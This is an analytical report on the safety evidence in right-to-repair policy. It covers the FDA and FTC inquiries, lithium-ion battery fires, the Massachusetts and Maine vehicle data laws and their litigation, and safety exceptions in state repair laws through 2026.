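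A delay is easier to justify if somebody uses the time. In October 2016, as the one-year delay ended, the Transportation Department's road safety agency published voluntary advice on vehicle cybersecurity, which urged carmakers not to use security measures that unduly restricted authorized independent repairers. NTIA had warned that a long delay would leave too little time to find out whether the exemption helped or hurt anyone before the next round of exemption reviews. The Copyright Office has not recommended a similar delay for a repair exemption since.

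Medical device makers challenged the 2021 exemption in court. A trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that the Library of Congress was immune from such a suit. In June 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed, holding that courts can review these exemptions as they review rules made by other agencies. Manufacturers can now argue in court that the Librarian ignored evidence of danger, and applicants who are refused an exemption can argue that the evidence of danger was too weak. Judges will decide only whether the Librarian had reasonable grounds for the decision, not whether a repair is safe.

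## How the FDA and the FTC tested the safety claims, 2016 to 2021

The Copyright Office had almost no accident data when it weighed predictions of accidents. Between 2016 and 2021, two other agencies looked for such data. The FDA examined whether independent companies were endangering patients when they serviced medical devices. The FTC examined whether manufacturers of phones, cars and other products had good reasons for restricting repair.

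### What the FDA found in its records

Medical device makers wanted the FDA to apply its quality rules to independent servicing companies. The agency asked for comments in March 2016, received 186, and held a two-day workshop that October. In 2017 Congress ordered the FDA to report on the safety of servicing by manufacturers and everyone else, and the agency published its *Report on the Quality, Safety, and Effectiveness of Servicing of Medical Devices* in May 2018.

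Commenters had sent in some alarming stories. In one, a ventilator contributed to two deaths abroad after an outside company reassembled it without an air filter. In another, a manufacturer had maintained its own anesthesia machines so badly that mold grew inside them. The FDA had not confirmed any of these stories. A search of published research found 502 articles, of which only one tried to answer the question. That study, of power wheelchairs, did not record who had done the repairs.

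The FDA's best source was its own database of adverse-event reports. Manufacturers must file a report when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. FDA staff searched the reports from March 1992 to June 2017 for any that explicitly mentioned a repair by an outside company. They found 4,301, including 40 deaths and 294 serious injuries. Most of the rest were about malfunctions that had not seriously hurt anyone.

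Only three of the 40 death reports contained enough information to establish that servicing had caused or contributed to the death. Two of the dead were engineers who were working on scanners at the time. The third death happened after a patient lift rail was reinstalled incorrectly. In a fourth case, a camera fell from an imaging system and killed a patient, but the FDA classified the work on that machine as remanufacturing, which means changing a device significantly rather than restoring it.

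A count of deaths means little without the number of repairs, because three deaths would be far more alarming in ten thousand repairs than in ten million. The FDA did not know how many repairs outside companies had made, or even how many companies there were. It searched a business directory for 130 servicing firms it already knew about, found only 34, and estimated from this that the country had between 16,520 and 20,830 such firms.

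Most reports also lacked the device's service history, so staff usually could not tell whether a repair was connected to the accident. Manufacturers had filed 4,240 of the 4,301 reports, and they had an interest in mentioning repairs done by others. The outside companies had no duty to report anything. The search also left out repairs by manufacturers and hospital staff, so it could not show whether outside companies did worse work than those groups.

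ECRI Institute, a health research organization, had searched 2.1 million reports from 2006 to 2015 in the same database for servicing errors by anyone in the trade. It found 86, or 0.004 percent, and concluded that there was no safety problem. That percentage is a share of accident reports, not of repairs, so it has the same weakness. ECRI also excluded botched repairs by patients and other lay people, so its figures cannot settle whether owners should repair their own devices.

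### Why the FDA proposed no new rules

The FDA concluded that there was not enough evidence to tell whether servicing posed a widespread danger that would justify burdensome new rules. It added that many manufacturers and outside companies did good work, and that the health system depended on the outside companies. ECRI Institute (2018) said it had given the agency "conclusive research", a stronger claim than the FDA made.

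In effect, the FDA put the burden of proof on the people who wanted more regulation. If it had instead required outside companies to prove that their work was safe, the same evidence would also have been insufficient.

AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, told the 2016 workshop that bad repairs went undetected because outside repair companies did not have to report accidents. Tremble (2018) made the device makers' case to Vermont legislators in *Third Party Servicing Q and A*, arguing that registering with the FDA and reporting data to it would not be prohibitively expensive. The FDA declined to require either. It said that hospitals and manufacturers already underreported accidents despite their legal duty to report them, and that people often failed to realize a repair was to blame, so more reports of the same kind would not reveal how often repairs went wrong.

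AdvaMed was right that missing reports do not prove safety. To calculate an accident rate, the FDA wanted manufacturers, hospitals and outside companies to pool figures on how many devices they serviced and how often something went wrong. It also promised guidance distinguishing servicing from remanufacturing, which it already regulated, because most of the accidents and complaints blamed on bad servicing involved remanufacturing. AdvaMed's *Comments on FDA Report on the Quality, Safety and Effectiveness of Servicing* credited the agency with a good-faith effort but disagreed with it in key respects.

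### What the FTC asked manufacturers to show

The FTC's inquiry covered a much wider range of products. In March 2019 the FTC asked the public for research on ten topics, including the factual basis for manufacturers' restrictions, the risks of repairs by owners and independent shops, and manufacturers' liability for injuries. It received 22 responses, most without empirical research, and 68 general comments. That July it held a half-day workshop for trade groups, repairers, security experts and state legislators. Congress later directed it to report on repair restrictions, and the FTC published *Nixing the Fix* in May 2021.

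Manufacturers' main safety argument was about lithium-ion batteries, which can go into thermal runaway, a cycle in which heat triggers reactions that produce more heat until the battery burns or explodes. George Kerchner of PRBA, the rechargeable battery industry's trade group, held up two cells at the workshop. Both were 18 millimeters wide and 65 millimeters long, but one might have been designed for a laptop and the other for a power tool, and mixing them up could start a fire.

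The FTC accepted that this could happen, but it thought manufacturers were partly responsible. The cells its staff looked at carried only a size code, and printing the chemistry on the label would make the mistake much less likely. Manufacturers also glue flat batteries into phones, which makes them easier to puncture during removal. They say that glue allows thinner, sturdier phones, which customers want. iFixit's *Don’t Ban Batteries* describes an informal test in which its staff stabbed batteries. Stabbing could start a fire, but a properly discharged battery was very unlikely to burn, and repairers need instructions to know to discharge it first.

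### One phone on a plane

Manufacturers gave the FTC one documented case of a dangerous independent repair. *Smoke Event, VH-PRX, Sydney Airport* describes the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation of it. In November 2011, a small passenger plane had just landed in Sydney when smoke began to rise near a seat. A crew member told the passenger to throw the smoking object, an iPhone 4, into the aisle, then used a fire extinguisher on it.

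X-rays showed a loose screw in the battery compartment. The screw had gradually damaged the battery until it short-circuited. Two other screws were in each other's places. The owner had broken the screen about six months earlier and had it replaced at a shop that Apple had not authorized.

The investigators warned about the risks of unauthorized repairers, and the case shows that a careless repair can start a fire on a plane, but not how often that happens or whether authorized technicians make such mistakes less often. The ATSB had no earlier record of a phone or other portable device catching fire by itself on an aircraft in Australia. The FTC pointed out that new phones can also catch fire. In 2016 Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 because of battery explosions, and the Federal Aviation Administration advised passengers not to turn the phones on or charge them.

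Manufacturers offered a few other figures. Microsoft reported at least 12 serious overheating incidents that damaged devices, which it blamed on power supplies that did not meet its standards. It also said it often received devices that had failed after outside repairs, but gave no number. Two farm and construction equipment groups surveyed dealers who had serviced modified machines, and 54 percent had seen modifications that removed or disabled safety features. The FTC set the survey aside because it concerned modification, not repair. The distinction is fair but does not fully resolve the equipment makers' concern, because software that lets an owner fix a safety system may also let the owner turn it off.

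### Data security and authorized shops

Manufacturers also warned that repairers could steal customers' photos and passwords, or leave a device open to hackers who might then attack other devices on the same network. The FTC found no empirical evidence that independent shops were "more or less likely" than authorized ones to compromise or misuse customer data. Repair campaigners replied that they wanted only diagnostic software and firmware patches. The FTC thought that shops with the same tools and information as authorized ones could protect customers equally well, but it had no data on how well independent shops had done so.

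At the workshop, FTC staff asked Walter Alcorn of the Consumer Technology Association whether his group had data showing that authorized repairers did better or more secure work. "I'm not aware that anybody has studied that," he said. He said he presumed and hoped that companies with valuable brands chose their repairers carefully.

Nathan Proctor, who runs a repair campaign for the consumer group U.S. PIRG, said authorization was a business relationship, not a technical qualification. Theresa McDonough, who repairs phones and computers in Vermont, said a manufacturer's training could cost $2,000 and that some manufacturers also required a line of credit and a minimum number of employees. Consumer Reports told the FTC that customers of independent shops were more satisfied than customers of factory service. But satisfaction is a poor measure of safety, because customers cannot see defects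 inside a phone, such as a loose screw.

Proctor said he could accept a licensing program for risky repairs if a public agency set it up, but he objected to manufacturers deciding what people could do with products after selling them. The FTC left open whether manufacturers should have to supply dangerous components to any owner who asks. It noted that European Union rules for washing machines let owners buy parts such as door seals but allow manufacturers to sell motors and circuit boards only to professionals.

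### What "scant evidence" means

The FTC told Congress that there was "scant evidence to support manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions", meaning that manufacturers had submitted little to back up their reasons. The FTC says that its findings rest mainly on the comments and research people sent in for the workshop, and it did not measure how often independent repairs injure people. Its strongest reason for thinking independent repair could be safe was that independent mechanics fix cars every day, though it cited no accident rates for car repairs.

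Campaigners often claimed more than the FTC had found. The fact sheet *Getting the Facts Straight on Right to Repair* restated the FTC's finding as "Independent repair is no less safe than manufacturer branded repair." But a lack of evidence that independent repair is more dangerous does not show that the two are equally safe, because there would also be no evidence if nobody had compared them.

Still, the manufacturers' silence suggests that they had no striking safety figures to show, though they may never have collected any. The FTC asked for data on injuries and liability in its public request, and asked about liability again in private meetings, but got almost nothing. Manufacturers were in a good position to collect some of the missing data, and one trade group told the FTC that appliance makers track the repairs their own networks complete. They could have reported how often those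 repairs failed, and how many devices reached them with damage from outside repairs. They also had a strong incentive to publish figures that made independent shops look dangerous. But they could not have calculated an accident rate for independent shops by themselves, because they rarely hear about outside repairs that go well.

The FTC held manufacturers and campaigners to different standards. It wanted data from manufacturers, but it called the campaigners' proposals "well supported" by comments and testimony. The difference is reasonable if a company that restricts what people do with their own property should have to justify the restriction. A 1975 warranty law already required that kind of justification. It bars manufacturers from making a warranty depend on the use of their own parts or service, unless they provide these free or get a waiver by convincing the FTC that the product needs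 them. By 2021 only three companies had asked for a waiver, and the FTC had refused them all.

The commissioners approved the report 4-0, but Christine Wilson and Noah Phillips noted that it had not analyzed manufacturers' intellectual property rights, which might justify some restrictions. Manufacturers also kept making the safety argument. When U.S. PIRG and iFixit petitioned the FTC for repair rules, four trade groups asked it to refuse. Communications Daily's *Tech, Telecom Groups Ask FTC to Deny Right-to-Repair Petition* (2024) reports their argument that companies would have to "share sensitive information" with consumers and independent shops, and that device makers were already expanding repair options with proper regard for safety and privacy.

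### Lithium-ion fires since the inquiries

Since then, lithium-ion batteries have become a deadly hazard in e-bikes and scooters. Consumer Reports cites a Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) count of 45 fire-related deaths linked to e-bikes, e-scooters and hoverboards from 2017 to 2024. Envo Drive, an e-bike vendor, reports that the CPSC counted 227 incidents from 2019 to 2023, including 195 fires, with 39 deaths and 181 injuries in all. These totals cover incidents whether or not anyone had repaired the battery.

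Much of the evidence suggests that the batteries themselves are at fault. In a 2025 statement, Commissioner Alexander Hoehn-Saric blamed a growing market in "cheap, shoddily made batteries", mostly from foreign manufacturers. According to the law firm Buchalter (2026), in 2025 the CPSC told people to stop using certain Rad Power Bikes batteries after 31 reported fires, some of which started while the batteries were in storage.

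In June 2026 the CPSC proposed a mandatory standard in *Safety Standard for Lithium-Ion Batteries Used in Micromobility Products* (2026). Its staff estimated that the standard would prevent about 90 percent of the deaths and injuries it could address. Beveridge & Diamond's *Electric Scooters and e-Bikes* explains that the proposal also covers replacement batteries, chargers made by other companies and kits for converting ordinary bicycles. That lends some support to Kerchner's warning about the wrong battery, because regulators do consider replacement parts a possible source of fires. But the CPSC would address the risk by requiring safer batteries and chargers, which an independent shop could install just as well as a dealer.

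These figures may also be too low. In a staff analysis, the CPSC warned that its fire data had no category for lithium-ion batteries, so staff could miss or mislabel a fire if the written account did not mention an e-bike or scooter. A house fire started by a badly replaced phone battery would probably be at least as hard to find.

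## The Massachusetts vehicle data law, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, Massachusetts voters approved a law requiring carmakers to open their cars' wireless systems to independent mechanics. Carmakers had warned that this might let a hacker take control of many cars at once and hurt people who had no part in any repair, a greater danger than that of a badly replaced phone battery, which mostly endangers the people near the phone. The carmakers were still fighting the law in court in 2026.

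The law concerns telematics, the data a car sends wirelessly. Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Closing Shop*, a report by repair campaigners, that most new cars transmit fault codes, oil life and location over the cellular network. If the owner of a General Motors car opts in, the company sends some alerts to a dealer, who can then contact the owner to arrange a service. An independent mechanic usually hears about the fault only when the owner brings the car in. The state's earlier repair law left out most telematics data.

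### What the ballot measure requires

From model year 2022, a carmaker that uses telematics in cars sold in Massachusetts must equip those cars with an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform". Owners must be able to use a phone app to get their car's mechanical data, meaning data related to diagnosing, repairing or maintaining it. They can also give a repair shop of their choice access to the platform, and that access must include the ability to send commands to the car's components when a repair requires it.

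Under a separate provision, mechanics must be able to use a car's on-board diagnostic system without the carmaker's authorization, unless a body independent of the carmakers runs a single authorization system for every make and model sold in the state. Owners and repair shops can sue to enforce the law. According to *Massachusetts Ballot Initiative Raises Privacy and Data Security Concerns for Connected Devices* (2020), a law firm's newsletter, they can recover three times their losses or $10,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

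Much of the later dispute was about the words "open access". Supporters pointed out that the law required the platform to be secure and shops to have the owner's permission. Opponents thought the law would force carmakers to remove the controls that kept strangers out.

### The campaign

Carmakers spent $25 million opposing the measure, according to Senator Warren's office (2023), and parts companies spent heavily supporting it. One television advertisement warned that a sexual predator could use a car's data to stalk victims. The National Network to End Domestic Violence had given the Copyright Office a similar warning in 2015. Stalking is a real danger, but the measure covered data related to repair, and a shop needed the owner's permission to see it. The advertisement was less convincing because it didn't explain how a stalker would get that permission or get around it.

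In *House Energy and Commerce Letter on Auto Safety Risks* (2020), opponents also asked Congress for a five-year block on state telematics access rules that could compromise safety, to leave time for a longer-term solution. Congress did not impose one before the election, and in November 75 percent of voters supported the measure.

### Reading data and sending commands

Reading data from a car and sending commands to it carry different risks. A mechanic who reads a fault code might learn that a sensor has failed. If the wrong person reads it, the owner loses some privacy. But some repairs also require the mechanic to send commands, for example to release the electronic parking brake or make the car accept a new part. Engineers call this write access. It can be more dangerous, because a brake command used in repairs could kill someone if it were sent to a car on a highway.

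The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was mainly worried about remote write access. Four months before the vote, its deputy administrator, James Owens, answered questions from Massachusetts legislators in a letter (NHTSA 2020). The agency advised carmakers to isolate a car's steering and brakes from its outside connections as far as possible, because a hacker cannot send them commands without a path. Owens thought the measure would force carmakers to build such a path.

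Owens also objected to standardization. If many models shared one design, a hacker who found a single flaw could attack all of them. A shared design can also get more testing, but a flaw that survives the testing still affects more cars. Owens also thought carmakers could not meet the deadline responsibly. The first 2022 models would go on sale as early as spring 2021, and he knew of no existing system that met the requirements, so carmakers might have to remove the security they already had.

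Owens's best evidence that remote attacks were possible was a 2015 recall of 1.4 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles, which came after two researchers showed they could take control of a Jeep over the internet. Carmakers had designed and controlled that system, so the recall is weak evidence about whether independent mechanics add danger. The marginal risk of the Massachusetts law is whatever risk the shared platform and its extra users add to cars that manufacturers can already access remotely, and Owens did not estimate it.

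Engineers could reduce that risk by separating the two kinds of access. A car might send fault codes over the cellular network but accept commands only from a device plugged into it or a few feet away, and block dangerous ones while it is moving. An attacker would then have to get near each car. An independent body could also issue digital credentials to repair shops and revoke them after misuse, though that body would be an attractive target for attackers.

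The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, sued the state in November 2020, arguing that the law conflicted with federal law and was therefore preempted, or overridden. In its complaint (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2020), the group objected that outsiders would get "unfettered access" to use and alter cars' data. After a trial in 2021, it argued in its *Plaintiff's Pre-Argument Brief* (2021) that complying would mean disabling cybersecurity controls.

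The state replied that carmakers had several ways to comply. Craig Smith, a security expert who testified for the state, said they were fully capable of building a secure system, according to Secure Repairs' *Statement on Ruling Upholding Massachusetts Auto Right to Repair Law*. The *Attorney General's Supplemental Brief on Post-Trial Evidence* (2022) proposed that carmakers supply a dongle (a small wireless device that plugs into the car) within months and build the shared platform later.

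By then Subaru and Kia had taken a cruder approach, switching off telematics in new cars sold in Massachusetts so that the platform requirement no longer applied. The state cited this as proof that carmakers could obey the law immediately. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replied in its *Plaintiff’s Supplemental Brief Regarding Issues Raised in the Attorney General’s Motion* (2022) that the two companies' decision did not change the issues before the court. The decision did show that the law could make cars less safe even if no one hacked them, because a car with no telematics cannot call for help after a crash.

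### Two letters in ten weeks

The state held off enforcing the law for more than two years while it waited for a ruling. Attorney General Andrea Campbell began enforcing it on June 1, 2023, two days after the court refused to stop her. On June 13, Kerry Kolodziej, an NHTSA lawyer, wrote to 22 carmakers that the federal Safety Act overrode the Massachusetts law because the two conflicted (NHTSA, 2023).

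Kolodziej argued that anyone with open remote access could interfere with steering, acceleration or brakes, and that "a malicious actor here or abroad" could attack many vehicles at once. Federal law forbids carmakers to sell vehicles they know have a safety defect, and they seemed to agree that a car with open remote access would have one. She also discouraged them from disabling telematics, as Subaru and Kia had, since emergency services, crash investigators and some recall repairs rely on it. A state official was now enforcing the law while a federal official told carmakers that obeying it could be illegal.

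Warren's office complained that the agency had sent the letter without warning. The Auto Care Association, which represents the parts and repair industry, argued that the agency had misread the law, which gives access to owners and the people they choose rather than to everyone.

On August 22, Kolodziej wrote to the state in a very different tone (NHTSA, 2023). She began by noting the agency's strong support for the right to repair. She understood from the attorney general's office that a carmaker could comply by offering wireless access only from close to the car, for instance over Bluetooth. She wrote that this would greatly reduce the danger of an attack on many cars at once, and that federal law would not override the state law for a carmaker that did it properly. The agency still thought carmakers would need time to build and test the system.

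Kolodziej's account of the danger had hardly changed. In June she had assumed that the Massachusetts law required remote access, but by August the state had told her that it did not. This new reading of the law was enough to explain the agency's change of position, though political criticism may have sped it up. She also said that the agency did not consider independent mechanics, or owners who do their own repairs, necessarily riskier than manufacturers or dealers.

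The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office replied the same day in its *Notice of Transmittal of Letter to National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2023). It confirmed that a short-range system could comply, but added that a platform could also use Wi-Fi or the cellular network. The two governments therefore agreed that a short-range design was legal, but did not agree about the long-range designs that had worried the agency.

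Repair businesses disliked the compromise. The Auto Care Association (2023) said it did not support a Bluetooth solution because such a solution would not create the level playing field voters expected. A dealer could still learn about a fault while the car was on the road, but an independent shop would have to wait until the car was parked outside. Wiens and colleagues quote a repair company's representative who would like to see the warning immediately, order the parts and call the customer.

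In a December letter, Representative Auchincloss's office (2023) asked why the agency accepted remote access for manufacturers if nobody was inherently riskier than anyone else. Part of the answer is that manufacturers already have that access and use it for safety work, and every additional company with remote access gives hackers another target. This is a reason to limit how many companies have access, but not a reason to let manufacturers use theirs to sell repairs. A rule could let a carmaker keep remote control of safety systems while requiring it to send fault codes to any shop the owner names, since the shop wouldn't need write access to receive them.

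### The 2025 ruling

On February 11, 2025, almost four years after the trial, Judge Denise Casper of the federal district court in Boston dismissed the carmakers' remaining claims. She held that the Alliance had no legal right (standing) to sue on behalf of all manufacturers. She also rejected the preemption argument. Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell* reports that she read the Massachusetts law as having a limited reach and found no clear conflict with federal law.

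MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025) quotes Casper's conclusion that the Alliance "has not met its burden to prove" that the law obstructed the purposes of Congress. Owners had carried the burden of proof before the Copyright Office, but once voters had put the right into state law, it fell on the carmakers. The ruling does not establish that any particular design is safe.

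According to WBUR (2025), the Alliance said the decision would "introduce potential security risks to our customers and their vehicles". Campbell called the decision a victory for the voters. The carmakers appealed in March.

### The appeal

Three judges of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, heard the case on February 3, 2026. *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026) describes the argument. The Alliance said the law allowed carmakers to control access only through a standardized platform, and since no such platform existed, the law effectively banned access controls. It also disputed the state's suggestion that a carmaker could switch off telematics. In other contexts, the Supreme Court has rejected the idea that a company can escape conflicting state and federal duties by leaving the market.

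One judge called this "a very good point" and said she was "troubled" by the result. Others noted that carmakers could still sell cars in Massachusetts, but only without telematics, which the federal agency considers important for safety. This is awkward for the state, because the easiest way to comply with its data-sharing law is to stop collecting the data.

The Auto Care Association's *Massachusetts Right to Repair* gives a different impression of the hearing, reporting that the Alliance conceded that its members could safely comply with the law as Casper had interpreted it. If so, the dispute is now more about what the law means than about whether anyone can build a safe system. Bigelow's account does not mention the concession, and the association has a stake in the outcome.

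The judges asked both sides to consider mediation with manufacturers and independent repairers to find a technical solution. The attorney general's office refused on February 25, saying that it had no power to amend the law and expected mediation to be "unproductive and dilatory". It also told the court that some manufacturers were using the case as a reason to delay compliance. Mediation might still have produced an agreed design, as the August 2023 letters nearly did, but a private agreement could not have changed what the law requires of carmakers.

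The appeal was still pending in late August (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026, *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*), and there was no sign of a ruling by early December.

### Maine

Maine's voters approved a similar law in November 2023 with over 84 percent of the vote. It calls for an "owner-authorized" platform rather than the "open access" platform in the Massachusetts law, so it is harder to claim that unauthorized people could get into the system. It also requires an independent entity to develop the system and manage access to it. The agency's warning about standardization still applies to Maine's law.

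That entity did not exist when carmakers had to start complying on January 5, 2025. The Alliance sued later that month, arguing in its *Complaint* that nobody could comply with the law without it. This argument is narrower than the one it made in Massachusetts, and stronger, because a carmaker cannot give mechanics access through an entity that does not exist. But the state could fix the problem by creating the entity.

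The court paused the case while a working group and then the legislature reconsidered the law. In January 2026 Governor Janet Mills vetoed a bill that would have significantly changed the law voters had approved. In April she signed another bill, LD 2211, which Bigelow and Wilson say leaves the carmakers' main duties largely intact. The bill set up a commission to oversee compliance, clarified that independent shops must get the same data as authorized dealers, and gave carmakers until September 1, 2027, to provide the platform. The Alliance told the court in August that it would continue its lawsuit and file an amended complaint by October 2.

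Congress has been more cautious than either state's voters. The REPAIR Act, introduced in February 2025, would have required carmakers to give owners wireless access to their cars' data on the same terms as dealers. In May 2026 a House committee removed the wireless provisions. The version it approved would turn the industry's voluntary agreements on repair information into law and have the FTC enforce them.

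## State repair laws and their safety exceptions, 2022 to 2026

Congress has never passed a general repair law, but nine states passed one between 2022 and 2026. Their laws require makers of phones, laptops and similar products to give owners and independent shops the parts, tools and manuals that authorized repairers get. Manufacturers warned legislators about injuries, hacking and theft, and legislators usually responded by adding exceptions to the bills.

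The nine states are New York, Minnesota, California, Oregon, Colorado, Washington, Texas, Connecticut and Kansas. This count leaves out laws that cover only vehicles, wheelchairs or farm machines. The Consumer Technology Association, a manufacturers' trade group, gave Colorado legislators this list in late April 2026. Three weeks earlier the group had counted eight, because Kansas had not yet acted. The Repair Association's *Learn About the Right to Repair* lists ten, adding Nevada. Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) names eight. It omits Connecticut and Kansas but includes Massachusetts, whose laws concern cars.

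### New York's changes at signing

New York's legislature passed the first of the nine laws in June 2022. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amend it. Hochul said the original bill could put security at risk and make injuries during repairs more likely. Techdirt's *Tech Lobbyists Are Trying To Kill Colorado’s Popular ‘Right To Repair’ Law* instead attributes the amendments to tech companies' dislike of the bill.

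Under the amended law, manufacturers do not have to hand over passwords or codes that override security features. If a badly installed part could hurt someone, the manufacturer may sell it already assembled with other parts. For example, a phone maker could sell a battery fixed inside a new casing, so that nobody risks a fire by prying out a glued battery. The customer pays for a casing they may not need, but can still get the phone repaired.

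The amendments also excluded products first sold before July 2023 and equipment sold only under business or government contracts. Safety does not explain the cutoff date, since a phone released in June 2023 is no more dangerous to repair than one released in July.

### What the nine laws leave out

The table lists the main safety exceptions in each law. A dash means the table lists no specific exception, but a manufacturer may still be able to refuse on that ground.

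| State and year passed | Products covered | Medical devices | Security functions | Injury risk | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2022 | Consumer electronics first sold from July 2023 | Excluded | No passwords or codes that override security | Maker may sell assembled parts instead of single components | Excludes equipment sold only under business or government contracts |
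| Minnesota, 2023 | Electronics and home appliances sold from July 2021 | Excluded | No tools that override an owner's anti-theft settings | — | Excluded |
| California, 2023 | Electronics and appliances of kinds normally used at home | Outside the product list | No tools that override an owner's anti-theft settings | — | Industrial equipment is outside the product list |
| Oregon, 2024 | Consumer electronics | Excluded | No tools that override privacy or anti-theft settings | — | Covers consumer products only |
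| Colorado, 2024 | Most electronics, including business equipment | Excluded, except powered wheelchairs | No tools that override privacy or anti-theft measures | — | Covered; a 2026 bill to exclude it failed |
| Washington, 2025 | Consumer electronics | Excluded | No tools that override privacy or anti-theft settings | — | Excluded, according to the Consumer Technology Association |
| Texas, 2025 | Consumer electronics with a wholesale price of at least $50 | Excluded | No source code or tools that override anti-theft measures | Life-safety repairs, on physical evidence (House committee version) | Excluded |
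| Connecticut, 2025 | Consumer electronics | — | — | — | Excluded, according to the Consumer Technology Association |
| Kansas, 2026 | Consumer electronics with a wholesale price of at least $50, first sold from July 2027 | Excluded | No source code or tools that override security locks | Life-safety repairs, on physical evidence | Excluded |

Most of these exceptions exempt a whole category of product, so a manufacturer does not have to show that repairing a particular device is dangerous. Most of the laws exempt medical devices, for example, even though the FDA had found too little evidence of danger to justify new rules for outside repair companies. Some manufacturers do not want this exemption. Nilesh Patel, who works for one of the largest medical device makers, told Colorado legislators that the company gives hospitals free repair tools so that they can return equipment to patients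 faster.

The Kansas Legislature's *Kansas digital right-to-repair act* (2026) lets a manufacturer withhold a part, tool or manual if the repair could threaten someone's life or health, but the manufacturer must give the consumer or the attorney general "physical evidence of the threat". The House committee's version of the Texas bill had the same clause, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. The FTC had asked manufacturers for similar evidence and mostly failed to get it. The Kansas act does not say how strong the evidence must be, and only the attorney general can take a manufacturer to court over it.

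Kansas's security exception does not require evidence. Manufacturers need not supply anything that would disable, reset or override security locks "or other security-related measures or functions", or anti-theft measures set by the owner, without the owner's authorization. If the authorization condition applies only to the anti-theft measures, a manufacturer could refuse to let owners reset a security function on their own laptops, but if it applies to the whole list, the owner's permission would be enough.

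The act also protects manufacturers from liability for injuries, lost data or privacy breaches that result from an independent repair. Nozick considered letting people take risks as long as they compensate anyone they hurt, and Kansas leaves the injured person to seek compensation from the repairer. This removes one of manufacturers' reasons for refusing access, the fear of being sued over someone else's faulty repair.

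Connecticut relies partly on warnings. Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), a guide for repair shops, explains that a shop without the manufacturer's authorization must tell the customer so in writing before the repair, and must disclose any used parts or parts from other makers. The notice lets the customer decide whether to accept the risk, but it does not protect anybody else.

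### Software-locked parts

A manufacturer can also control repair after the shop has the part. Through parts pairing, software ties a component to one device, so a replacement screen may not work fully until the manufacturer approves it. In 2024 Oregon became the first state to limit the practice. Its law bars manufacturers of new devices from using software to disable a working replacement part, reduce the device's performance or show misleading warnings about the part.

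Apple opposed the limit. John Perry, who worked on secure repair at the company, told Oregon legislators that it would weaken security and privacy by forcing manufacturers to accept parts of unknown origin. This concern is strongest for parts such as fingerprint readers, because a tampered one might let a stranger into the phone, and much weaker for a battery or charging port. Oregon still lets manufacturers withhold tools that would override an owner's privacy or anti-theft settings, but they may not use security as a reason to disable every unapproved part.

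Colorado adopted a similar ban two months later. Texas and Kansas let manufacturers require remote authorization or an internet connection before a part or tool will work, so a shop in those states could receive the right part and still need the manufacturer's permission to use it.

Xerox objected to Colorado's ban on parts pairing. It wrote that federal law requires its machines to have features that deter counterfeiting and let the police trace printed pages, and that it could not comply with both laws. It asked Colorado only to permit parts pairing in printers and similar devices. Xerox named the device, the feature and the law it might break, but legislators could not check the details because Xerox said the security agencies' directives were confidential.

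### Wheelchairs and tractors

Colorado's first repair law, passed in 2022, covers powered wheelchairs. The other laws mostly exclude medical devices, but someone whose wheelchair breaks down may be unable to leave home until it is fixed. The person who would be harmed by a bad repair is usually also the person harmed by a long wait. Connecticut addressed the wait without opening up repair. Its 2024 law requires authorized dealers to make timely repairs, including home visits for complex wheelchairs, according to Compliance & Risks' *State by State Comparison Right to Repair Legislation Across the US* (2026).

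In 2023 Colorado passed the first state law on repairing farm equipment. Three years later it was still the only one, according to iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole*. In April 2026 the Iowa House voted 70–18 for a similar bill, Vinton Today reported, but at the end of August Techdirt did not list Iowa among the states with repair laws.

Many diesel engines spray a liquid called diesel exhaust fluid into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides, and the engine may lose power if that system fails. Manufacturers' main safety argument about tractors is that farmers who can repair the system can also switch it off, which would harm everyone who breathes the exhaust. Colorado's law therefore does not let owners use repair tools to evade emissions rules or permanently disable safety warnings.

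Some supporters of repair have made the manufacturers' argument easier. Representative Derek Wulf, who advocated for the Iowa bill, said that anyone who buys a machine should be free to repair and modify it without the maker's approval, according to Iowa Public Radio's *‘Right to repair’ farm equipment bill passes Iowa House* (2026). Wulf also backed a separate bill on repairing exhaust fluid systems, which he called "costly and burdensome" in News From The States' *Farmers could repair diesel exhaust fluid systems under House-passed bill*. Farmers who want to repair these systems want them to work, but Wulf's comment is less reassuring because it suggests he would prefer that farmers didn't need them.

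Regulators have nevertheless moved closer to the farmers' position. In February 2026 the EPA issued guidance that the Clean Air Act does not stop farmers from temporarily overriding emissions controls to repair them. In July Deere, which a group of farmers had also sued, settled the FTC's lawsuit. The settlement covers restarts after an emissions fault and gives farmers across the country some of what only Colorado had written into law, but it applies only to Deere.

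### Colorado's critical infrastructure bill

Colorado's 2024 electronics law took effect on January 1, 2026. Unlike consumer laws in other states, it covers equipment sold to businesses, including servers, routers and network switches, which connect computers in an office. Less than six weeks after the law took effect, Senators John Carson, a Republican, and Marc Snyder, a Democrat, introduced SB26-090 to exempt some of that equipment.

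Under the first version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-090* (2026), the repair law would not apply to information technology equipment "intended for use in critical infrastructure". The bill used the federal definition of critical infrastructure but did not list any products or specify who would decide whether a product qualified.

Louis Rossmann, a repair campaigner, told a Senate committee on April 2 that manufacturers would make that decision themselves. 404 Media's *Data Center Tech Lobbyists Fearmonger* quotes him as saying that a company that knew the Pentagon bought its laptops could declare the whole line exempt. Most of the witnesses opposed the bill, but the committee approved it 5–0. The bill's sponsors said they might narrow the definition later.

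#### The security case

Cisco, which makes much of the world's networking equipment, was the bill's most prominent supporter. Its representative, Joseph Lee, told the committee that a home router is fundamentally different from equipment that manages a power grid or protects confidential state data. IBM and several trade groups also supported the bill.

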